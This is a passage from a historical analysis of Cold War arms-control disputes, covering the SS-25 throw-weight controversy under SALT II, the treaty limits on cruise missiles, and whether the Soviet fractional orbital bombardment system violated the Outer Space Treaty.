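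The Soviet Union did not disclose the specifications of either missile. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of staff, said in June 1986 that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25. He gave technical reasons, which Washington rejected.

Ratios alone show how large the American errors would have had to be. The table sets the American estimate of the SS-13's throw-weight at 100 and applies the treaty's calculation, which divides the difference between the two missiles' throw-weights by the SS-13's.

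| Assumption | SS-13 | SS-25 | Excess over SS-13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDA's figure | 100 | 150 | 50% |
| Gertz's report | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| ACDA's figure, with a 10% error in each missile's estimate | 110 | 135 | 23% |
| ACDA's figure, with larger errors in both estimates | 120 | 126 | 5% |
| ACDA's figure, with the whole error in the SS-13 | 143 | 150 | 5% |

If the American estimate of the SS-25's throw-weight was right, the Soviet claim required the SS-13's true throw-weight to be about 43 percent above the American estimate. If both estimates were wrong, as Akhromeyev said, errors of 20 percent for the SS-13 and 16 percent for the SS-25 would have been enough. On the figures Gertz reported, if only the SS-13 estimate was wrong, the missile's true throw-weight would have needed to be about 91 percent above it.

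The definition of throw-weight may have accounted for some of the difference. SALT II counted the reentry vehicles, the decoys and other aids to penetrating defences, and the devices that aimed or released the reentry vehicles. That included the SS-25's "bus", a small powered section that steers after the main rocket stages have finished. The SS-13 had no bus. A missile without one normally steers with equipment on its last main stage. The treaty didn't count that equipment, because it excluded any device for aiming a single warhead that could add more than 1,000 metres per second to the warhead's speed, as a main stage does. Moving guidance equipment from the last stage into a bus could therefore raise a missile's counted throw-weight even if the missile lifted no more than before. On ACDA's figure, though, this could explain the whole gap only if the SS-13's uncounted equipment weighed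 43 percent as much as its entire counted payload, which seems a lot for a guidance system.

### A baseline from the 1960s

The SS-13 was a poor baseline for such a precise test. The United States had watched its trials in the mid-1960s with weaker sensors than it had later and, according to Pike and Rich, never obtained complete data on its launch-weight or throw-weight. The Soviets could hardly have settled the matter by flying it again under observation, because the Americans would have suspected them of choosing a payload that supported their case.

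Humphrey had warned of such a problem in 1980. American estimates of the volume of existing Soviet missiles were reportedly uncertain by about 10 percent, and he asked how anyone could verify a 5 percent change. His example was slightly off, because the treaty limited length and diameter separately, not volume, and a missile 5 percent longer and 5 percent wider has about 16 percent more volume. But his objection is stronger for throw-weight, which cannot be measured from a photograph.

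Uncertainty of this kind supports the Soviet case less than it first appears to. It would have made a missile 8 percent over the baseline impossible to judge, but the SS-25 was estimated to be 50 percent over. The table shows that correcting both estimates by 10 percent in Moscow's favour would still leave it well past the limit. The Soviet case therefore depends on how inaccurate the American data on the SS-13 were, and the administration did not publish its margin of error.

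### Encrypted test data

During flight tests, missiles radio measurements such as speed, acceleration and fuel consumption to the ground, usually over 40 to 60 channels. This data is called telemetry. A rocket's acceleration depends on its thrust and its remaining weight, so foreign analysts who intercept enough channels can estimate the load it is carrying. If the testing state encrypts the channels, analysts lose much of that evidence.

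To keep U.S. interception methods secret, American negotiators were for years under orders not to discuss telemetry until a Soviet negotiator brought it up. The CIA wanted a complete ban on encrypting telemetry, but the treaty allowed each side to encrypt it except where doing so "impedes verification of compliance". The negotiators did not agree on criteria for deciding when that happened.

In July and December 1978 the Soviets heavily encrypted data from two tests of the SS-18, a large missile, including data that would have helped the Americans estimate its throw-weight. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, maintained in a note to the Soviet ambassador that encryption on those dates had impeded verification. The ambassador accepted the note, but Moscow refused to acknowledge directly that similar encryption would violate SALT II.

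Soviet encryption of telemetry increased from about 1981. Reports of the share encrypted ranged from 30 to 98 percent, and the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260* described the encryption as "almost total". Officials said the SS-25's telemetry was the most heavily encrypted. Earle thought the Soviets encrypted more once Washington had made clear that it would not ratify the treaty, though he called this view subjective.

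The Soviets denied impeding verification and, according to official sources, offered to discuss the subject if the Americans named the channels they needed. The Americans replied that the Soviets already knew which ones. A list would have shown the Soviets which signals American analysts found useful, and perhaps which they could intercept. But without one, the United States could not point to a specific Soviet failure.

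The American charges were somewhat in tension. In August 1985, Gertz (1985) reported in *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts* that encryption had prevented the United States from identifying the characteristics of new missiles. Four months later, the White House said it had convincing evidence of the SS-25's throw-weight. Both claims could be true, since radars, ships and aircraft also tracked the tests, and a partial record may be enough to establish a large difference in throw-weight. Encryption also affected only the data on the new missile. Even if the Soviets had broadcast every reading from the SS-25 unencrypted, the Americans would still have had only their old data on the SS-13.

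### The ratio of warhead to throw-weight

The United States had a second charge that would apply if the Soviet account of the missile's ancestry was right. SALT II required that, on an existing type of ICBM with a single warhead and a bus, the warhead weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight. On most missiles with multiple warheads, the warheads made up about half the throw-weight, and the bus, its fuel and the guidance system made up most of the rest. A single-warhead missile with a much lighter warhead would have spare capacity, which its owner could later fill with more warheads.

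Pike and Rich reported that American intelligence estimated the SS-25's warhead at between 40 and 50 percent of its throw-weight. The White House argued that the missile was prohibited whether or not it was a new type, because the Soviets had already used their one new-type exception on the SS-24, and the SS-25's warhead was too light for an existing type.

The Soviets said the warhead weighed more than half the throw-weight, and implied that they had flown a lighter package of instruments in its place during the tests. This fitted badly with Akhromeyev's claim that the United States had overestimated the throw-weight, because a missile with the heavier warhead would carry more than the Americans had observed. Adding weight to the warhead to bring it up to half would also have increased the throw-weight. If the warhead started at 40 percent and nothing else changed, the total would have risen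 by 20 percent.

The Soviets had another possible defence, because SALT II had a looser rule for single-warhead missiles without a bus. The SS-13 had no bus, and some administration officials expected Moscow to claim that its successor, the SS-25, came under the same rule. The Soviets did not pursue this argument, which would have meant applying the rule to a missile that had a bus.

The ratio charge had little military importance. Two warheads of the same weight would have left at most a fifth of the missile's throw-weight for everything else, and Pike and Rich thought it improbable that the SS-25 could carry even one extra warhead.

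### What independent analysts concluded

Pike and Rich argued in March 1984 that no one could call the SS-25 a violation without conclusive evidence that it exceeded the SS-13 by more than 5 percent. They accepted that, from the American point of view, the Soviets had broken the spirit of the rule, and suspected that Moscow had planned to use the SS-13 in this way when the negotiators drafted the treaty. They also saw little danger in the missile. Many American defence analysts favoured mobile missiles with one warhead because they were hard to destroy and posed less of a first-strike threat.

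Steven Miller, who taught defence studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in *SALT Shakers* (1985) that "the treaty is clear; the evidence is not." He cited a finding by the Arms Control Association, a private group that supported SALT, that American intelligence on the SS-13 was less solid than on newer missiles. The administration's own officials were divided about its wider case. One called its December 1985 report on Soviet violations a "political document", according to The Press' *Arms experts fault report* (1985).

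Miller's distinction is useful, but it understates the treaty's faults. The 5 percent rule was clear as arithmetic, but the negotiators applied it to missiles whose weights they had not agreed on. They could have exchanged measurements for every existing type or, as Pike and Rich recommended in hindsight, listed the types that each side could modernise. Pike and Rich's verdict on the evidence is less convincing now. They wrote after four or five test flights, and the 50 percent figure that ACDA later gave is hard to reconcile with the Soviet claim unless the old data were very poor.

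The United States raised the dispute in the Standing Consultative Commission, but the two governments never resolved it. In June 1985 Reagan declared that the Soviet Union could not correct the violation, and he reserved the right to build a second new type in response. The Soviets pointed out that the United States was already planning two, the MX and the single-warhead Midgetman. American officials replied that the Midgetman was far from its first flight test and that the treaty restricted only testing and deployment. By June 1986 Weinberger counted 72 deployed SS-25s, "each one a violation". Reagan cited the SS-25 and one other Soviet programme when he gave up SALT II's limits. The United States exceeded those limits on 28 November 1986, when it deployed its 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles.

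### New types under START I and the RS-24

During the START negotiations, the Soviets resisted any use of throw-weight to identify a new type, according to the American arms negotiator Edward Rowny in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. The 1991 treaty kept throw-weight as a criterion, but with a much higher threshold and an extra condition.

| Change that makes an ICBM a new type | SALT II, 1979 | START I, 1991 |
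|---|---|---|
| Number of stages, or propellant of any stage | Any change | Any change |
| Launch-weight | More than 5% | 10% or more |
| Length | More than 5% | 10% or more, for the first stage or for the missile without its front section |
| Diameter | More than 5%, at the widest point | 5% or more, for the first stage |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% | 21% or more, if the first stage's length also changes by 5% or more |

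Under START I, a difference in throw-weight no longer made a missile a new type unless the length of its first stage, which inspectors could measure, had also changed. The 50 percent difference in throw-weight that ACDA claimed for the SS-25 would not have been enough by itself.

START I also fixed some of the weaknesses the SS-25 had exposed. The parties exchanged technical data on their existing missiles. They agreed to give each other recordings of telemetry and, with narrow exceptions, not to encrypt it. Throw-weight, the treaty's measure of payload, covered everything that separated from the final stage, including test instruments, except the protective shroud. A counting rule dealt with spare capacity on new types with one warhead. The parties divided 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, and the missile counted as carrying at least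 as many warheads as the next whole number below the result. A single-warhead missile would thus count as having two or more if its warhead weighed less than a fifth of the throw-weight.

START I allowed new types of ICBM other than heavy ones, but it assigned each type a number of warheads and barred states from raising that number. On 29 May 2007 Russia first tested the RS-24, a missile with several warheads that closely resembled the Topol-M, which START I counted as having one. After needing the SS-25 to count as an old missile in the 1980s, Moscow now needed the RS-24 to count as a new one, because it could not lawfully test a Topol-M with more than one warhead. Russian officials presented the RS-24 as new, while some American critics argued that it was a Topol-M with extra warheads and therefore a violation.

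START I expired on 5 December 2009 with that argument unsettled. The two governments signed its successor, New START, in April 2010. The new treaty listed the RS-24 and the Topol-M as separate existing types, while American intelligence went on calling them two versions of one missile, the SS-27. This difference no longer affected the warhead count, because New START counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile.

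## Cruise missiles in SALT II and its protocol

Unlike the SS-19 and the SS-25, which were plainly ICBMs whatever they weighed, cruise missiles did not belong to any of the classes the SALT negotiators had started with. A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that carries a warhead and relies on wings for lift for most of its flight. SALT II covered cruise missiles in both the treaty itself and a protocol, and each set a range threshold of 600 kilometres. Above that range, the treaty allowed cruise missiles on aircraft and counted the bombers that carried them. The protocol, due to expire at the end of 1981, barred both sides from deploying them at sea or on land.

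| | Air-launched, above 600 km | Sea- and ground-launched, above 600 km |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Treaty | Protocol |
| Deployment | Allowed on heavy bombers, which counted toward the ceilings | Banned |
| Flight tests | Allowed from bombers and a few test aircraft, with one warhead | Allowed with one warhead |
| Planned expiry | 31 December 1985 | 31 December 1981 |

### One airframe with several uses

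The SALT categories depended on launchers that satellites could count: silos, submarines' ballistic missile tubes, and heavy bombers. A cruise missile could use launchers built for other purposes. The American Tomahawk was 21 inches (53 centimetres) wide so that it would fit the torpedo tubes of attack submarines, which SALT did not limit. *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken 1980) describes versions for launch from submarines, the ground and bombers, all with the same engine and guidance system.

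The nuclear Tomahawk had flown more than 2,000 miles (3,200 kilometres) in tests. The US Navy also wanted a conventional anti-ship version with a range of 400 nautical miles (about 740 kilometres). Huisken thought all the versions might look the same from outside, despite differing in range, warhead and purpose.

This uncertainty could matter a great deal for submarines. The Navy planned to put two or three nuclear Tomahawks on each attack submarine, but a boat could hold more than 20. The United States had 72 such submarines in service and 28 more planned or under construction, and a fleet of 100 would carry 200 to 300 of the missiles under the American plan or over 2,000 if every boat were full. The Soviets could not have told the two cases apart by satellite.

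When the programme began in 1972, some American officials were counting on verification problems, which they argued would probably keep cruise missiles out of SALT permanently. They also hoped to use the new missile as a bargaining chip, because the Soviet Union had cruise missiles on its ships and had refused to discuss them.

### The dispute over Vladivostok

At Vladivostok in November 1974, Ford and Brezhnev agreed that some missiles carried by bombers would count toward the ceiling of 2,400. Kissinger told reporters on 3 December that "airborne missiles" with a range above 600 kilometres would count individually. He did not say whether he meant ballistic missiles, cruise missiles or both. The Soviets insisted that the rule covered both, while the Americans insisted that it covered only ballistic missiles.

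Under the Soviet reading of that word, each long-range cruise missile on a B-52 would have counted toward the ceiling of 2,400. The missiles on 120 B-52s carrying 20 each would have filled it.

Huisken sided with the Soviets. The only long-range missile the United States was then developing for its bombers was a cruise missile, so the American reading would mean that Ford had limited a weapon his country had no plans to build. A senior Pentagon official also said that the Soviets had expressed deep concern about the cruise missile programmes to people who were at Vladivostok. In the Americans' favour, Kissinger had first offered limits on bomber-launched missiles in exchange for new limits on heavy Soviet ICBMs, and the Vladivostok accord contained no such new limits. Carter said in 1977 that Ford and Kissinger had both told him they never agreed to restrict cruise missiles. Huisken's inference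 is persuasive, but he wrote before either government had published the text.

In January 1976, while Kissinger was trying to trade cruise missiles on ships against the Backfire, the Soviets changed their position. They would accept air-launched cruise missiles with ranges up to 2,500 kilometres if each aircraft carrying them counted as one MIRVed weapon. They still wanted a ban on sea- and ground-launched missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres. The 1979 settlement followed this outline closely but dropped the 2,500-kilometre limit and made the ban temporary.

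### Counting the bombers

Under the treaty, a bomber equipped for cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres counted once toward the overall ceiling, like any heavy bomber. It also counted toward a lower ceiling of 1,320, which it shared with launchers of MIRVed missiles. Those launchers were limited to 1,200, so a side with the full 1,200 could also have 120 cruise missile bombers, but had to give up one launcher for each additional bomber.

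The United States broke the limit of 1,320 in November 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*. If the 131st bomber put the total one over the limit, that implies the country then had 1,190 launchers of MIRVed missiles.

The negotiators also limited how many missiles each aircraft could carry. The Soviets had wanted every 20 missiles to count as one MIRVed weapon, and the Americans every 35. They settled on a maximum average of 28 across all cruise missile bombers, with no more than 20 on existing types. A force split evenly between B-52s with 20 missiles and new aircraft with 36 would have just met the average limit. The treaty assigned to each bomber the largest number of missiles for which any bomber of its type was equipped, so nobody had to count the missiles loaded.

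SALT II still counted each ballistic missile carried by an aircraft separately, the method Kissinger had described in 1974. It would therefore have counted 120 bombers with 20 missiles each as 2,400 weapons if the missiles were ballistic, but as 120 if they were cruise missiles. The difference had some military reason, since a cruise missile took hours to arrive and was of little use in a surprise attack. But the United States also badly wanted air-launched cruise missiles after cancelling the B-1 bomber in 1977, and it planned to make 3,400 of them between 1980 and 1986.

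Counting aircraft raised the question of which aircraft would be allowed to carry the missiles. The United States wanted to be free to put them on wide-bodied transports. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, warned that this would reduce the treaty to a "scrap of paper", and Moscow argued that a transport with 60 missiles should count as three weapons. In the final text, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, each side agreed not to convert aircraft other than bombers into cruise missile carriers, except for up to sixteen aircraft for testing. The treaty defined a bomber as an aircraft of a type "initially constructed" to carry bombs or missiles.

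### Visible differences between aircraft

The treaty set two standards for distinguishing a cruise missile bomber from similar aircraft. A B-52 without long-range cruise missiles needed only some external feature that set it apart from a B-52 with them. Most other aircraft needed functionally related observable differences, meaning features that indicated the aircraft could not serve as a cruise missile bomber. The lack of any means of carrying the missile might have met this second standard, but a painted stripe would not have.

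The stricter standard applied where a mistake would have affected more than one limit. Every B-52 already counted toward the overall ceiling, so a mistake about its missiles would have affected only the total of 1,320. A bomber of a lighter type would have counted toward both totals or neither, so a mistake about its missiles would have affected both.

The Backfire was a bomber of this kind. In February 1979 American officials disclosed that the Soviet Union had tested a new cruise missile from a Backfire at ranges of about 750 miles (1,200 kilometres). SALT II classed any type of bomber equipped for such missiles as heavy, so the tests could have undone years of bargaining over the aircraft. The exception for test aircraft could prevent this. It covered planes "other than heavy bombers" that had tested long-range cruise missiles before 7 March 1979. Those planes could continue such tests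 for six months after the treaty took effect, and after that only if they had functionally related observable differences from the rest of their type. The clause does not name the Backfire, but it closely fits the Soviet test aircraft.

Both governments declared that they had no bombers equipped for cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres as of November 1978, according to the agreed data that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. The Soviet figure is slightly odd, because Huisken lists an older Soviet missile, the AS-3, with a range above 600 kilometres. The Soviets may have retired it by then, or its range may have been shorter under the treaty's definition.

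### What counted as 600 kilometres

The treaty and the protocol defined range in identical words, as the maximum distance a missile can cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured by projecting its flight path onto the Earth's surface (Federation of American Scientists, *Protocol to the Treaty*). Range therefore included every turn on the way to the target.

Cruise missiles turn a lot in flight. The American ones navigated by comparing the height of the ground below with a stored map, and planners could route them around defences and mountains. In 1978, while a 2,500-kilometre limit on air-launched missiles was still under discussion, the Americans wanted the limit to mean the straight-line distance from launch to target. The Pentagon asked that missiles be allowed to fly up to 3,750 kilometres to reach a target 2,500 kilometres away, while the US Arms Control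 and Disarmament Agency thought 3,250 was enough. By the same proportions, a missile that could fly 600 kilometres might only reach a target 400 to 460 kilometres away.

The disagreement ended when the negotiators gave up on limiting the range of air-launched missiles. Gromyko reportedly told the Americans, "You can fly your cruise missile around the world if you like." From then on, the 600-kilometre line only determined which missiles the rules covered.

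The phrase "standard design mode" was imprecise because the agreed statements did not specify a height or speed. Jet engines burn more fuel per kilometre at low altitude, so one missile could have two quite different ranges. Kissinger had raised the same issue with the Soviets about the Backfire in 1976.

Under the type rule in the agreed statements, a single flight test beyond 600 kilometres made every missile of that type count as long-range. A shorter-range missile was exempt only if externally observable design features distinguished it. The United States had already flown the Tomahawk far beyond 600 kilometres, so a version with a smaller fuel tank in the same body would have counted as long-range, regardless of how far it could fly.

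The definition also covered any guided, unmanned "weapon-delivery vehicle" that flew on wings, whatever its warhead. In 1977 the Americans had tried to allow conventional missiles on aircraft that would not count toward the ceilings. They gave this up because the Soviets might have armed Backfires with nuclear missiles and called the missiles conventional. In December 1978 Gromyko insisted on covering every cruise missile, and unarmed drones as well. The final text exempted drones if they looked different from cruise missiles, and banned converting drones into cruise missiles with ranges over 600 kilometres, or the reverse.

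The 600-kilometre threshold suited the Soviets better. They had preferred it in 1975, while the Americans proposed about 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres. The longest-ranged Soviet anti-ship missiles, the SS-N-12 and SS-N-19, could fly 550 kilometres. Edward Lacey, who wrote about sea-launched missiles for the Naval Submarine League some years later, pointed out that the definition let the Soviets keep large numbers of such weapons. He saw "nothing sacred" in it and noted that a 300-kilometre threshold would have covered several of them.

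### Why both sides accepted a temporary ban

The idea of a protocol dates from the Ford administration. A planning paper in the Ford Library proposed putting the unresolved major issues into a new protocol, with a commitment to keep negotiating. The proposal would have left most cruise missiles and the Backfire unlimited "for time being". The Soviets wanted limits at once. In March 1977 they rejected Carter's first proposals, including one to defer limits on both weapons to the next round of talks, SALT III.

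In May the two governments agreed on a three-part structure: a treaty lasting to 1985, a three-year protocol for the most contentious weapons, and a statement of principles for SALT III. Washington first offered a protocol that would limit tests of sea- and ground-launched cruise missiles to 600 kilometres. By September the limit applied only to deployment, so the United States could keep developing and testing the missiles at full range. The final protocol banned tests only of long-range cruise missiles with several separately targeted warheads.

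Moscow had wanted these limits in the treaty. Paul Nitze, an American critic of SALT II, claimed that in early 1979 the Soviets were still pressing for the ban to last until 1985. They settled for less partly because they expected to renew it, and said so. Huisken thinks that by then they worried less about American submarines than about West Germany, which might acquire an accurate long-range missile with a conventional warhead and later fit it with a nuclear one. The Soviets also sought an explicit ban on passing the technology to American allies, but in 1978 they tentatively accepted a general promise not to circumvent the treaty through other states.

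An expiry date let the Americans make the ban acceptable to NATO. Several European governments wanted ground-launched cruise missiles to counter the SS-20, a new Soviet missile aimed at Western Europe. In December 1977, Harold Brown assured NATO ministers that the proposed treaty would not prevent the eventual deployment of ground-launched cruise missiles. Many Europeans were still uneasy, because they thought Washington would come under pressure to make the ban permanent.

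### A postponement that protected the missiles

Officially, the protocol deferred further negotiation on cruise missiles and mobile ICBMs to SALT III, according to the American negotiating history that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. There was a serious case for waiting, because nobody had found a way to tell a nuclear Tomahawk from a conventional one by satellite, or to count the missiles inside a submarine. Trying to solve these problems in the main treaty might have caused it to fail.

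But the timing suggests that the protocol also protected weapons the United States had already chosen to build. American officials told critics that the country could not have violated the limits even if it had wanted to, because the missiles would not be ready. In a record in the Ford Library, apparently of a meeting in January 1976, one participant argued for keeping the right to deploy land-based cruise missiles in substantial numbers and expected that in five years they would be able to reach the Soviet Union. The protocol was to expire in 1981, five years after that meeting.

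The United States used the time to develop its missiles. It began developing the ground-launched version in 1977, continued with the submarine version, and had two competing designs for its bombers in advanced development. On 12 December 1979, less than six months after Carter signed the protocol, NATO ministers approved the deployment of 464 ground-launched cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, to begin in 1983. The cruise missiles would go to five European countries. The protocol did not block the plan, though Dutch and Belgian reservations left part of it in doubt.

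The technical problem was real, but it was hard to solve largely because the United States wanted to keep the missiles. The Soviets had proposed a permanent ban on sea- and ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres, and Washington objected mainly because it would lose the weapon. A ban would have been easier to check than a quota, since one confirmed long-range missile would have proved a violation. Checking it would still have been difficult, because permitted shorter-range missiles could look much the same.

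The postponement also favoured the side with more to gain from further development. A ban on deployment barely constrains a state whose missile is still in testing. By the time the ban expires, the state may have a finished weapon, allies who expect to receive it and an industry ready to produce it, which all make the ban harder to renew. The Soviets hoped the rule would become a precedent and some American critics feared it would, but NATO's decision suggests that both overestimated the force of precedent.

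The protocol's dates also worked against Moscow. It was to take effect on the same day as the treaty, but its end date was fixed, so every delay in ratification shortened it. Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* reported that the three years agreed in 1977 had become two and a half by the time of signature. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off the treaty, and the protocol never became legally binding.

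### After the end of 1981

The protocol's expiry date passed without a replacement. The United States developed nuclear and conventional versions of the sea-launched Tomahawk for targets on land, and a third version for attacking ships. The Soviet Union developed two long-range missiles for submarines. One of them, the SS-NX-21, also fitted a standard torpedo tube, so the United States now faced the counting problem it had created for the Soviets. Ground-launched missiles, by contrast, came under the 1987 ban.

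At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the two governments agreed in principle that a separate agreement could cover sea-launched missiles. The Americans said they could accept equal numbers if someone found a way to verify them. The Soviets wanted to confine the missiles to submarines, which would have ruled out American plans to put them on surface ships. Lacey outlined a compromise with 300 nuclear missiles on submarines and 300 on surface ships, each group confined to two classes of vessel. The limit on submarine classes would have fitted both sides' plans, while the limit on surface ship classes would have been an American concession. He still opposed signing anything until the verification problem was solved, because the missiles were small and most fitted ordinary torpedo tubes.

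### Air- and sea-launched missiles under START I

START I, signed in 1991, kept the 600-kilometre line and again treated cruise missiles differently depending on where they were launched from. It counted warheads as well as launchers, so it had to assign a number of warheads to each bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. Each of the first 150 American bombers counted as ten warheads but could be equipped for up to 20 missiles, and each of the first 180 Soviet bombers counted as eight but could be equipped for up to 16. Beyond those totals, each bomber counted as the number of missiles it was actually equipped to carry.

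At the maximum loading, 150 American bombers could carry 3,000 missiles but would count as only 1,500 warheads, a quarter of the 6,000 that the treaty allowed. As in SALT II, neither side had to look inside an aircraft to know how many warheads to count for it, but that number was no longer meant to be the most the aircraft could hold.

Nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles stayed outside the treaty. Each government promised to declare every year how many of these missiles with a range above 600 kilometres it planned to deploy over the following five years, and to keep the number at or below 880. The declarations were only politically binding, and they gave neither side a right to inspect the other's ships or submarines.

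## Fractional orbital weapons and the Outer Space Treaty

Whether SALT II limited a cruise missile depended on the missile's range. The Outer Space Treaty, which took effect in October 1967, instead bans the act of putting nuclear weapons into orbit. Within a month, American officials were arguing over whether a new Soviet missile would do that. The missile would enter a low orbit, then brake before completing a full circle of the Earth, dropping its warhead on a target along the way.

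Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, disclosed the Soviet tests at a press conference on 3 November 1967. He called the suspected weapon a Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, or FOBS, and thought it could be ready for use in 1968.

### How its flight differed from an ICBM's

An ICBM's warhead follows an arc down to its target without braking. McNamara said that arc peaks at about 800 miles (1,300 kilometres), according to the LBJ Library's transcript, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967). A fractional orbital missile would stay about 100 miles (160 kilometres) up, moving fast enough to keep circling the Earth. A rocket engine would slow it about 500 miles (800 kilometres) and three minutes from the target to bring the warhead down.

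Flying low delayed detection by ordinary radar, which cannot see below the horizon. If R is the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometres) and h is an object's height, the object comes into view at this distance along the ground:

distance = R × arccos(R ÷ (R + h))

The result is about 3,800 kilometres for an ICBM warhead at the top of its arc, but only 1,400 kilometres for an object 160 kilometres up. At orbital speed, the lower object covers that distance in about three minutes.

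The missile could also approach from the south. The main American warning radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), faced north, and a missile fired southward around the other side of the planet could avoid them. The Soviet test vehicles took 87.8 minutes to complete an orbit, so the southern route, three-quarters of an orbit, would take about 66 minutes, roughly twice an ICBM's flight time. McNamara said the flight could be up to ten minutes shorter than an ICBM's, which can only be true of the northern route.

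| | Ordinary ICBM | Fractional orbital missile |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest height | About 1,300 km | About 160 km |
| Approach to the United States | From the north | From any direction, including the south |
| Flight time | About 30 minutes | Up to 10 minutes less from the north, about an hour from the south |
| Warning from BMEWS | About 15 minutes | Less, or none on some paths |
| Warhead on the Soviet R-36 rocket | 8 to 20 megatons | 1 to 3 megatons |
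| Accuracy | Higher | Too low to attack missile silos |

McNamara thought the Soviets had accepted the smaller warhead and poorer accuracy to catch American bombers on the ground. The United States had about 40 strategic bomber bases, and the crews relied on warning from BMEWS to get airborne. He said that new over-the-horizon radars, which could detect a missile near its launch site, would restore about 15 minutes of warning. They would give even more warning of an attack by the southern route, because the missile would have farther to fly.

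Memos in the LBJ Library's *Further Thoughts on FOBS* (2025) show that White House staff disagreed about how well these radars worked. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff reported that the radars had detected 105 of 109 launches. Against an older Soviet missile that resembled a FOBS on radar, they had detected 18 of 20 launches by day and 13 of 18 at night. His colleague Robert Ginsburgh thought these rates were too low. He expected 11 to 16 minutes of warning, but the bombers needed 15.

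Ginsburgh also feared that the Soviets would explode a FOBS warhead over the United States every two minutes for about 35 minutes, to keep American missiles in their silos until Soviet ICBMs arrived. That would have taken about 18 missiles. Keeny replied that no attacker could rely on the tactic, because its effect on a given missile would depend on minor details of the missile's design. The Soviets eventually deployed 18 launchers, but the match may be a coincidence.

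### The Soviet tests

The first two flights, on 17 September and 2 November 1966, apparently ended with the vehicles exploding in orbit. By mid-October 1967 the New York Times had counted nine launches, in an article the LBJ Library keeps with the transcript. In November, Time's *The Space Bomb* put the total at eleven. Two more launches in the intervening weeks would explain the difference.

In a typical test, the rocket took off eastward from Tyuratam and entered an orbit between 135 and 213 kilometres high. The vehicle came down at Kapustin Yar, also on Soviet territory, just before completing a circuit. American analysts could track the flights but did not know their purpose. On 17 October, a memo to Edward Welsh, executive secretary of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, listed four possibilities. Its writer concluded that the Soviets were most likely practising the return of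 spacecraft from the Moon. He pointed out that a missile launched due east would not reach the United States, but admitted that the radio signals resembled those from warhead tests. Just over two weeks later, McNamara said the evidence favoured a weapon.

The Soviet Union began deploying its fractional orbital bombardment system in 1968, using a modified R-36 missile, according to The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition*.

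### Three meanings of "in orbit"

In Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, states undertake "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction. They also promise not to put such weapons on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or "station such weapons in outer space in any other manner". The article does not specify how far an object must travel to be in orbit.

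When a reporter asked McNamara whether the Soviets had agreed to keep weapons out of space, he replied that they had agreed "not to place warheads in full orbit", although the word "full" does not appear in Article IV. He said this orbit was only fractional and therefore not a violation. When another reporter pressed him, he answered, "Read the agreement and you will see why it isn't."

Welsh objected the next day, working from press reports. He argued that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to complete a revolution, even if it is brought down before completing one. On this view, a FOBS with a nuclear warhead would break the treaty. His definition also clearly distinguishes a FOBS from an ICBM, whose path meets the ground without any braking.

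Keeny replied to Welsh on 8 November, accepting that a FOBS technically entered orbit, but he did not think the negotiators had meant to cover it. In his view, they had wanted to stop states from stationing nuclear weapons overhead in peacetime for terror or blackmail, and had deliberately left out missiles such as ICBMs. Council staff repeated this argument in a statement drafted for Senator John Sherman Cooper. The Space Review's essay credits that statement to McNamara, but McNamara's own public argument was about whether the weapon completed a full orbit.

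The three readings lead to different results only when a weapon actually flies with a warhead.

| Case | Orbital speed (Welsh) | Full circuit (McNamara) | Stationing (Keeny) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM with a warhead | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| FOBS test without a warhead | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| FOBS with a warhead | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Weapon that circles several times in wartime, then strikes | Banned | Banned | Arguably allowed |
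| Armed satellite kept up in peacetime | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Welsh's reading best fits the ordinary meaning of "orbit". The phrase "in any other manner" gives Keeny's reading some support, because it suggests that placing a weapon in orbit is one way of stationing it. But the treaty uses "place" for orbit and "station" for the rest, and a lawyer could argue that the difference was deliberate. Under Keeny's reading, whether the treaty bans a weapon also depends on why and when a state launches it.

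McNamara's reading has the weakest basis in the treaty's text, though its boundary is the easiest to observe. It would permit an armed vehicle that came down after 99 percent of a circuit and forbid one that came down after 101 percent. Observers could not tell which kind a vehicle was until its braking engine fired. McNamara conceded that the Soviet vehicle could circle the Earth several times, but he considered this unlikely because it would add warning time and expose the weapon to attack.

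Keeny worried about that concession because McNamara, by stressing the full orbit, had implied that a flight of several orbits would be a violation, even though such a test would also be lawful without a warhead. He recommended "soft pedalling" the distinction until the government had decided how it would respond to such a test.

### The argument about warheads

American officials agreed most easily about the warhead. Article IV covers objects "carrying nuclear weapons", and nobody in Washington had any evidence that the Soviet test vehicles carried one. Welsh agreed with Keeny that an empty vehicle did not breach the treaty. The treaty did not ban developing or testing a missile that could carry a nuclear weapon into orbit.

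That was a good argument about the treaty's wording, but the facts behind it were hard to check. The treaty gave no one a right to inspect spacecraft in orbit. In 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned that the United States could not verify whether an orbiting object contained a weapon of mass destruction, according to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit*. Officials preparing for questions from Congress in February 1967 accepted that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify. But they reasoned that one bomb in orbit would not change the balance of power, and they expected to notice a programme large enough to do so. The Soviets also had an obvious reason to leave out live warheads, since they were landing the vehicles on their own territory and had already lost two in explosions.

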